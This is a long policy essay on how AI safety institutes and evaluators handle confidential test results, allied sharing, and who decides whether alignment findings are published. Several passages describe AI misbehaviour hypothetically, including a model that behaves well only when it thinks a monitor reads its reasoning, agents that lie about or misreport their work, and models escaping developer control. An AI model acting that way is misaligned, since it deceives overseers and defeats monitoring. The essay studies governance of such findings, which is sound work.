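In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave a firmer impression than Anthropic's analysis supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

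Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on acceleration. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate competitors. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little practical means of enforcing the demand, especially against a company whose records are in California.

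### A flaw in a secret model

Suppose Company A lets UK AISI test an unreleased model and explains how it trained the model. The institute finds that the model behaves well when it thinks a monitor is reading its reasoning and much worse when it does not. The cause seems to be a training stage that rewards reasoning the monitor classifies as harmless. Several competitors probably use a similar stage. The testing agreement protects whatever A supplied and lets A redact it from reports, but does not mention general findings.

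The institute can and should tell A about the flaw at once. Describing the flaw to others without revealing A's secrets is harder. Staff could take an open model, add a training stage based entirely on published papers and see whether the same behaviour appears. If it does, they can describe the flaw without mentioning A's model, data or methods.

A might still object that the institute only knew where to look because of confidential information. English courts can stop someone from using a secret as a "springboard", even if the final product contains none of it. The institute would have a good answer, because the worry is already public. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. A flaw that nobody had predicted would be harder to separate from the confidential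 information that revealed it.

| Recipient | What the institute could share without A's consent | What would need A's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The flaw as reproduced in an open model, and how to test for it | A's name, if the model is still secret, and transcripts of its answers |
| Other companies | The same, before publication, with an urgent request to run the test | Details of A's training stage |
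| Grantees | The open model, the test and money to look for a remedy | Access to A's model under a confidentiality agreement |

Leaving out company A's name may not hide its identity from other companies. If everyone in the industry knows that the institute is testing models from three companies, each of the other two can rule itself out and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The institute could reduce this risk by running the test on several released models and reporting all the results together. These tests would also show whether the flaw is as common as the institute suspects.

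For grantees, the open model is usually better than A's, even if A would agree to share. A professor who has seen A's secrets may need clearance for every later paper on the subject, and could never be quite sure which ideas came from A. Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a grantee might also be handling secrets that belong to a funder's competitor. If another grantee discovers the flaw independently and prepares to publish while the institute is still keeping it secret, the institute should let the paper appear, since any request to wait would hint that the finding was right.

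If staff cannot reproduce the flaw outside A's model, they could say little more than that they found a serious problem in a model they tested, that the developer knows and that they are withholding the details. That would alert other developers without helping them much. If A then prepared to release the model unrepaired, the institute might have to rely on the public-interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish leaked documents that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine used by the police, because innocent drivers could be convicted on faulty readings. A model that deceives its overseers is arguably a comparable danger, but a government lawyer would not want to test this in court, and other companies would notice that the institute had disclosed A's confidential information.

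An American official in the same position would have to be more careful because the Trade Secrets Act carries criminal penalties. Officials in Brussels could rely on Article 78, which expressly permits them to issue warnings.

Settling in advance how to handle general findings would remove much of the difficulty. The testing agreement could let the institute publish anything it reproduces without the company's information, after allowing 90 days for repairs, a common deadline for software flaws. A company might hesitate to sign, but it would also receive the same warnings when the institute found flaws in a competitor's model.

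### What confidentiality buys

Without a promise of secrecy, UK AISI would have had much less to report about unreleased models, and METR could not have interviewed Anthropic's researchers or read the private version of the company's risk report. Even from a heavily redacted assessment, the public learned something that Anthropic had played down in its own report. UK AISI has no legal power to demand access, so a few leaks could end the arrangement.

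The same dependence makes evaluators cautious. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced the pilot, including the decision to let a company leave silently. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These concessions are small, and METR stands by its conclusions, but each favours the companies. A public institute that relies on voluntary access will face the same pressure, and its ministers may also want those companies to invest in the country.

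Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot act as a check at all, because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses these ties. But it also told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator controlled by the company would be unlikely to do.

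Funding can also tie evaluators to the companies they assess. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A publicly funded institute avoids this problem in its testing work, but the people who work in public bodies can still have interests in AI companies. Onwurah also asked in her letter how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, including on AI, after taking a senior role at Anthropic, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. Parliament has exempted ARIA from the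 Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have few ways to check.

Readers can judge a redacted report better if the evaluator is allowed to describe the redactions. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that the company had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures revealed no training methods. UK AISI could ask for the same right in its own agreements and print a similar statement in every report, including those from which the company removed nothing, so that readers can tell a complete report from a redacted one.

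## Sharing results among allied institutes

An evaluator can tell the public that a company removed part of a report, but an allied government may want to read the missing part. Most allies have no leading AI company, so they depend on Britain and the United States for findings about unreleased models. A government that receives these findings can use them to protect its people, but it can also leak them.

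### A network of ten members

Government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets out plans for members to share their most relevant research and the results of their own evaluations, in both cases "as appropriate". It does not define the phrase, and no member has to share anything.

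In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now concentrates on how to measure AI systems. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence as reasons for CAISI, the US member, to take part. With those aims, CAISI has little reason to share unfavourable findings about American models.

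The network completed its first guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on choosing and running tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most questions about testing agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of whether a model lies about its work is a propensity evaluation, so the guidance covers little of what an alignment programme would most want to compare with its allies. The members intend to write more guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

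### Three joint tests

For a pilot in late 2024, CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team measured 89.9% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why their results differed. They had extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which measured the highest score, had spent extra time improving its prompts.

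An allied institute that receives only a score cannot tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the test. It also needs the test method, which is often more sensitive than the score when the test measures dangerous abilities.

Nine of the ten members took part in a second exercise, which covered several languages, according to the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). The United States did not join that exercise or a third one, on AI agents, whose results appeared in July 2025. In one task described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would have left that tweet out or asked the user what to do.

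Even with the best combinations of model and task, the agents behaved safely only about 60–70% of the time, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the two exercises used different models and topics. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. In a separate set of hacking tests, faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so those scores may understate the agents' ability.

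The institutes learned a lot about testing from these exercises without having to share unpublished flaws or company secrets. They used mainly public test questions and, in the third exercise, identified the models by code letters instead of names.

### What the bilateral agreements cover

Britain has made closer arrangements with individual countries. The table compares their published terms.

| Agreement | What the parties plan to share | What the published terms leave out |
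|---|---|---|
| US and UK, April 2024 | Testing methods, research, staff, and information from across their work | Any duty to hand over a particular result |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Information on new AI capabilities and risks, research findings, testing practice | Access to unreleased models, and rules on confidentiality |
| UK and Germany, June 2026 | Testing practice and expertise | Research findings, results on particular models, and access to models |

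The agreement between the UK and US institutes is the broadest. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A company's testing agreement can therefore prevent an exchange that both governments want. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes would share access to models, but this presumably also depends on the developer.

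The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions joint research with Britain on measuring and managing risks. Australia was still setting up its institute when the two countries signed the memorandum. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges, which matter because visiting researchers learn things that don't get written in reports.

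Germany had even less to exchange, since its National Security Council decided to create an institute only on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*). The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, reprinted by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, also takes account of the EU AI Office's powers over AI models. Both 2026 agreements fit a British plan, reported in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI, which the United States and China dominate.

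Governments usually publish only summaries of such agreements, but the Australian Government published the full text of the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information. Each side should treat what it receives as confidential and coordinate public announcements with the other. The memorandum is not legally binding, and neither government can take a dispute to court.

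### Sorting information by risk

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the whole network. Sharing has three main benefits for them. If governments agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness earns the trust of countries that cannot inspect the leading companies themselves. Other institutes can also take on some of the work instead of repeating it.

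The main reason for caution is that a developer may stop volunteering information if it finds that its secrets have reached nine other governments. A leak could also help a rival state catch up or help a criminal misuse a model. Thurnherr adds that attackers can use the same techniques that testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The paper also notes that if all the institutes adopt the same methods, they may all miss the same problem.

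Thurnherr's framework sorts information by whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger national security. Institutes should share by default when neither is true. Thurnherr calls these cases "no brainers", and they include evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents. Detailed test methods, early research results and findings about models already on the market fall in the "gray area". "High trust" information, such as unreleased models and the results of testing them, should stay out of the network for now, though an institute might share it with one close ally.

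| Item | Place in the scheme | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General design of a test for false reports | Share by default | It reveals no company secrets and hardly helps an attacker |
| The same test's full tasks and prompts | Gray area | A leak could help attackers |
| A flaw in a named model on sale | Gray area | The developer may object, and an attacker might exploit the flaw |
| A flaw in a named unreleased model | High trust | The developer supplied the model in confidence |
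| A training method that makes models more honest and better at long tasks | High trust | It raises capability |

The flaw moves to a less restrictive category on the day the company releases the model. A warning would be most valuable to an ally before then, while the developer can still repair the model and hospitals can still decide not to use it, but the framework restricts sharing during that period to protect companies' trust. An institute could partly get round this by sending its allies a test for the flaw without naming the model.

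The training method fits the framework poorly. Thurnherr puts algorithmic secrets in the high-trust category mainly with companies in mind, but the university team from the opening example owns its honesty method and may post it online next month. Withholding the method from Canada until then would achieve very little. The restriction makes more sense for a method that an institute develops itself and does not intend to publish. Even then, most allied institutes train no large models, so they have little use for a training method. A warning that AI agents may soon get much better at long tasks would help them more.

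Canada's institute is less cautious than Thurnherr about sharing methods of attack. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that evaluators could securely send the details of a jailbreak to developers and other members of the network, while the public gets only a general description. It also advises evaluators to withhold a large share of their test questions from the public, because developers' models may otherwise learn the answers in training. A jailbreak can be urgent for every country where people use the model, which is a good reason to take some risk of a leak.

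### Passing a result to a third country

In intelligence work, the government that supplies information usually decides who else may see it, a rule called originator control. If UK AISI told Australia about a flaw under such a rule, Australia would need British permission before telling Japan. The memorandum between Australia and Canada does not require consent, but a recipient that wants to disclose something should "seek to provide reasonable notice" and warn the third party that the material is confidential.

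The memorandum also lets a recipient use anything it discovers independently, provided it has evidence that it did not rely on the other side's information. An Australian team close to finding the same flaw might therefore be better off not reading the British report, because it could then publish its own work without having to prove where the idea came from.

The developer's contract with UK AISI may also restrict sharing. If it allows only British officials to see the results, the agreement with the United States does not override that. The easiest solution is to name the allied institutes in the testing contract before the work begins. Some companies would probably agree to share results with two or three institutes but not with nine.

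Institutes have to share classified results through other channels, usually under security agreements in which governments recognise one another's clearances. Four members of the AI network, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, already exchange secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Kenya and Singapore, which are also members of the network, do not have the same access. If UK AISI classified a finding so that it could share it safely with the United States, the finding would be harder to share with most of the network.

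Security depends heavily on the weakest recipient. Suppose each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a particular document within a year, independently of the others. If two institutes hold it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. With ten holders, it is about 18%. If one of those ten has poor security and a 20% chance of a leak, the overall chance rises to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why an institute might share a dangerous result with one ally and a harmless one with everyone. Freedom-of-information laws add to the risk of disclosure, because a shared document is subject to a different law in each country that holds it.

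### Britain's exclusion after 1946

An ally can also lose access because the other country changes its law. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed in Quebec to cooperate on the atomic bomb and not to give information about it to third parties without each other's consent. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. The following year Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war.

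When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, most members did not know that the United States had promised to share nuclear research with Britain. The Act prohibited exchanging most nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. It used scarce money and scientists to repeat work that some of those scientists had already done in America.

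Fear of leaks helped keep the restrictions in place. In early 1950, while the two governments were discussing closer cooperation, Klaus Fuchs, a former member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The discussions soon collapsed. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. An agreement signed that July restored close cooperation and, with amendments, is still in force.

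The two countries still shared signals intelligence, under a secret agreement they had signed in March 1946, five months before the Act became law. That agreement later grew into the Five Eyes alliance. Britain had its own interception stations and codebreakers and could offer something in return every day. UK AISI is in a somewhat similar position today, because it has a larger budget than CAISI and test results that Washington might want.

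### American control over British testing

A US export order in June 2026 showed how quickly an American decision could affect allies. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off. The ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

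The order itself would therefore have cut off UK AISI's foreign staff, and the shutdown cut off everyone else. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It is unclear whether these partners included any allied institute, or whether UK AISI had to abandon a test. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

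Another dispute followed in September, when Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI despite having already shown it to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This may have been an isolated decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had let the institute test an earlier Mythos model in April, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

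*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites newspaper reports that by 11 October the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing. The 2024 agreement gave Britain no clear right to object, because it does not oblige either government to let the other test a model.

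In December the United States briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on weaknesses that AI companies had found in widely used ciphers. The Record reported that the British agency confirmed the findings were new and valid. The centre's parent body, GCHQ, has been the NSA's partner since the 1946 intelligence agreement, so both sides already had cleared staff and secure channels. Such briefings work much better for sharing warnings and tests than for sharing training methods, which officials cannot use without passing them to a developer.

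### What rivals could share

China does not belong to the network, but if a Chinese or American model escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a biological weapon, people in other countries would suffer too. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether joint safety research between rival states would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They judged work on verification and on shared protocols most suitable for cooperation.

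Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. If two countries promised to limit the computing used to train any one model, each would need a way to measure the other's computing without seeing its models or data. Both would have to understand the measuring device, since neither would trust one that only the other could inspect. A rival learns little about building a better model from research on verification, though a device installed in a data centre could give the rival a chance to spy.

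Shared protocols carry less risk, because neither side has to reveal a model's scores or its developer's training methods. American and Chinese institutes could agree on what counts as a serious incident, whom to call and what to report in the first hour. They could also compare general procedures for testing a dangerous model without letting it reach the internet.

Protecting models from theft is a harder case. Better security at a Chinese laboratory would keep a powerful model away from criminals, much as American advice on permissive action links made it harder for anyone to set off a Soviet weapon without authorization. But better security would also make the laboratory harder for American intelligence agencies to penetrate, so they might oppose the exchange.

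Tests for misbehaviour are easier to share than methods for correcting it, but researchers can sometimes turn a test into a method. The honesty team could give Chinese researchers a program that compares a model's report with a log of what the model did. A laboratory in Hangzhou could use the program to measure how often its models misreport their work. It could also reward models during training for passing the test, and so reproduce much of the method the team had withheld, including the improvement on long tasks.

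## Who decides what is released

Someone would have to decide whether the honesty team could give its test to a laboratory in Hangzhou. In earlier cases, the decision-maker was a physicist, a university's lawyer, a committee of biologists, an intelligence director or a White House official. They reached different decisions partly because they had different information and different things to lose.

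### Seven possible deciders

The table gives rough judgements, based mostly on those cases.

| Decider | What it knows best | What it gains from | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The method, and how easily others could copy it | Publishing first | Releases too readily, and overrates the work's originality |
| University or institute | Its contracts and legal position | Grants, licence income, a quiet life | Gives way to whoever can sue it or pay it |
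| Funder | The original proposal and similar projects | Visible results without a scandal | Approves early and notices a second use late |
| Expert board | The science | The respect of colleagues | Takes months, and may side with its own field |
| Security agency | Attackers, foreign laboratories, its own operations | Preventing leaks and gaining secrets | Withholds too much, or keeps a result for its own use |
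| Minister | Advice from several departments | Good headlines and economic growth | Follows the politics of the month |
| Legislature or court | The law and the public's complaints | Votes, or a judgment that survives appeal | Acts late, on little technical knowledge |

A security agency's mistakes are the hardest to see, particularly when it wrongly blocks a paper. If AI agents go on misreporting their work because the agency blocked a paper that could have helped prevent it, nobody will trace the harm to the agency, whereas journalists will ask who approved a paper if a criminal uses its method. The agency may also be right more often than its critics think, since it often cannot show them its evidence.

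Legislatures and courts are bad at judging whether a particular manuscript should be published. In the *Progressive* case, a judge had to rule on the physics of hydrogen bombs, and his order blocking publication was still in force when the information became public. But a legislature can set deadlines and reporting duties that no agency would impose on itself.

The risk of a wrong release also depends on how many parties can decide to publish. Suppose five laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If each can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 41%. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone. If publication requires a majority of the five, the chance of a wrong release falls to about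 0.9%.

Giving every laboratory a veto makes it more likely that harmless results will be suppressed. If five laboratories judge a harmless result independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Majority voting makes both wrongful suppression and wrongful release less likely, but it helps less when judgments aren't independent, and people who read the same manuscript and hear the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes.

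### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies that find a flaw in widely used software can tell the software's maker, who will usually repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are the agencies' interests in the outcome. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. Before then, the public had only a censored version of older rules, which a digital-rights group had obtained by suing.

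Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the White House budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and runs the secretariat, which receives and circulates the flaws.

An agency that finds a new flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other members within one working day, and they have five more working days to agree or object. Agencies that disagree get another seven working days to settle the matter before it goes to the board, which meets monthly and votes if it cannot reach a consensus.

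The published criteria fall into four groups. The longest concerns defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a repair. The board also considers the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military operations, and the effects on the government's relations with companies and with other countries. By default, the board tells the maker about the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Members can also choose a middle course, such as advising users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

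An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, but the software's maker and its customers do not know about the vote and so cannot appeal.

Critics have found several weaknesses in the process. It rests on presidential policy, and a 2017 bill to put it into law failed. The board has no members from outside the government. Agreements with outside suppliers can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016, under the earlier rules, the FBI paid for a tool to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the underlying flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

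The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only after someone had stolen the attack. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disrupt British hospitals and many other victims. It is not public whether the board ever reviewed the flaw.

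A secret flaw is more dangerous if other people soon find it too. In 2017 RAND researchers estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws each year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20%. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 25% at the RAND rate and 67% at the highest estimate. Both studies predate AI models that search software for flaws, so both rates are probably too low now, and a yearly review makes less sense than it did when rediscovery took years.

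The process also shows that a public count can reveal little. In 2019 Congress required annual reports, with an unclassified part for the public. The first public figures, for 2023, reported 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year. The figures did not include the number kept secret, so people outside the government could not calculate what share it discloses.

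### A committee for each restriction

Navaie proposes a very different decision-maker for alignment research. Navaie's four-level ladder, which runs from public release to delayed release, lets a team publish the evidence for a safety claim while restricting the means of reproducing the capability. For a method that makes AI agents honest, the team could publish evidence including its advance predictions, its results and failures, and a list of what it does not know, while restricting the trained model, the code and the prompts.

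This separation works well for a test or a dangerous prompt but less well for a training method, because a sceptical reader will want to know what data the team used, how long it trained the model and which steps mattered. Those answers would give a competent laboratory most of what it needs to reproduce the method. Vetted replicators could check the method privately, but the public would have to trust their report.

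Every restriction would go to a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert. If a result will be used to justify releasing a model or a government decision, a standing board with minutes would take over, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments. The committee has to complete a form covering five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
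- how likely and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or restricted access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

An unanswered question counts against the restriction. The committee members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsideration. Anyone can contest the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to reconsider on time. A new committee then decides the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

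These rules are stricter than any that govern the Alignment Project's grantees, and they make restrictions much easier to challenge than the equities process does. They also have weaknesses. The form covers the harm release could do but not the safety benefits that would be lost through secrecy. Its question about misuse works for threats from criminals and hostile states, but not for a method that speeds up every laboratory, since no particular group would be misusing it. The lead researcher is one of the three people who judge the paper, and Navaie does not say how the three should vote. Companies could also replace the outside expert with their own safety staff where the knowledge is proprietary, although more serious safety claims would still need a named external reviewer.

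No one has yet tested the committee. Navaie's small trial tested a separate system for scoring papers, in which two people agreed on 83% of 24 scores. A public programme could test the committee cheaply by sending ten finished papers to two committees and comparing their decisions. Vetted outsiders who are given access also need funding, since few scientists will repeat someone else's experiment unpaid. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute important claims. For the Alignment Project's £27 million, that would be £1.35 million to £2.7 million.

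### What national projects leave open

Proposals for large national AI projects describe buildings and security in more detail than publication rules. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes sorting work into three tiers before it begins. Companies could continue with green projects, which use or extend existing models. For orange projects, such as building slightly stronger models, companies would disclose their plans to the government in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights private. Red projects, the riskiest, would include very large training runs and take place only in secure government data centres.

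Hammond also wants outside scientists to study the internal workings of large models at government testbeds, and researchers in secure facilities to deliberately train models to misbehave. Academics would expect to publish what they found at a testbed. Reports on the misbehaving models might help other developers even more, but they would come from the most secret sites. The essay gives no rule for publishing either kind of result and does not say who would decide. The officials it proposes would be embedded in the Energy Department or a civilian agency such as NIST, which handle secrecy very differently.

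The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan-style AGI programme in November 2024 asked for long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top priority in defence procurement, but offered no policy on publishing results. *America's Superintelligence Project*, from 2025, starts from the danger of Chinese spying. That danger is a reason for a centralised project to limit who sees its work, but it does not settle who should set the limits. Mark and Scher give the decision to government agencies, which are the most inclined to withhold.

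The Apollo programme offers another model. The 1958 law that created NASA told the agency to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and results, except for classified information and anything protected by other laws. A similar law would require a public alignment agency to justify each secret, reversing the practice of the Manhattan Project, whose officials had to justify each disclosure. It would not settle hard cases, because "appropriate" is open to argument and rockets that carry astronauts share technology with missiles. But researchers could cite the law when an official asked them to delay publication.

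### The Super Intelligence Force

The closest thing the United States has to a central decision-maker on AI is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. He had not said at the time what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

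The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the task force will make recommendations to the president. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi that these might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

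None of this is a power to publish or withhold research. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The reports do not explain what would happen to a company that did not give warning, or whether anyone outside the government would see the warnings.

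The members have more power in their own jobs than the charter seems to give them as a group. Clayton can classify government information. Sean Cairncross was among the officials reported to have told CAISI to stop publishing, and he and Clayton will run a working group on a safety pledge that AI executives signed in September. Even a polite request from such people carries weight, whatever the charter says. The members also disagree. Curi reports that the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff have encouraged some oversight of models, while Michael and the adviser David Sacks worry more about slowing development. A question about publication could therefore get a different answer depending on which of them received it.

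### Three results before two deciders

Suppose a government institute submits three results to two honest and competent review bodies: a board of ministries and security agencies modelled on the equities process, and a committee that follows Navaie's rules.

The institute's first result is a set of 300 tasks in which a model can gain by lying about its work. Models from three companies lie. The board would treat this as a software flaw and quickly tell the companies, unless an intelligence agency wanted to exploit the weakness in a foreign model. The board would have no duty to tell anyone else. The committee would publish the test's design and each model's score, but give the tasks only to vetted researchers who want to replicate the result. Neither would make the tasks public, but only the committee would let customers know which models lied.

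The next result is an oversight method in which a second model checks an AI agent's work at every step. The agent lies half as often and finishes 60% of a set of long jobs instead of 50%. The board's members would see a commercial advantage, a tool for the armed forces and a danger to hospitals. The board would probably pass the method in confidence to the country's own AI companies, although the usual reason for disclosure, letting a software maker fix a flaw, does not apply. The committee would worry mainly about criminals with open models. One paragraph is enough to explain the method, so redaction would be useless, and the committee would probably record a delay of perhaps three months and then publish.

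Under the board's plan, domestic companies get models that are more honest and perform better, foreign models remain dishonest, and no independent scientist can check whether the method works. The committee's plan gives everyone both improvements after three months, and it does more for safety. The board's plan is attractive if a short lead over rivals matters a great deal, but the lead would probably last only months because engineers at several companies would know the method.

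The last result comes from interpretability research. The institute's staff examine a model's internal computations during training and discover that it learns nothing more from a third of the text after the early stages. Leaving that text out saves almost a third of the computing. The board would keep this finding from rivals, then offer it to domestic companies. The committee would struggle to complete its form, because nobody in particular would misuse the shortcut. Since an incomplete form counts against secrecy, the committee would publish the result.

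Someone who fears faster progress everywhere would object to both. The shortcut adds little to safety, perhaps a week. Suppose it has a 90% chance of working in large models, would bring capabilities forward by two months if it did, and would take a company six months to rediscover. By the formula used for interpretability research, publication would advance capabilities by an expected 1.8 months and safety by a quarter of a month, a net loss of about a month and a half. The best decision may be to file the result and work on something else. Neither decider would choose this unless its rules required it to count general acceleration as a harm.

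### Rules for any decider

Choosing a better decider would not remove these differences, but rules can limit the damage from the decider's usual mistakes. The criteria should be set before the results are known, because an official who has learned that a method would help a national company can easily find a principle that favours keeping it secret. The equities process and Navaie's form both have published criteria, which CAISI's halt lacked. For alignment research, a public programme would need to add questions to Navaie's form about what safety work secrecy would prevent and whether release would speed up everyone.

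Part of the decision can also be made before the research starts. Hammond's tiers do this for whole projects. A grant agreement could be more precise. It could name a set of long tasks, require the team to run them every three months, and trigger a review if the score rises by more than a tenth. The oversight method would trigger a review, but the deception test would not. The researchers would know the terms before they took the money. Some might hide a gain to avoid the review, so the funder could adopt Navaie's idea of random checks on finished work.

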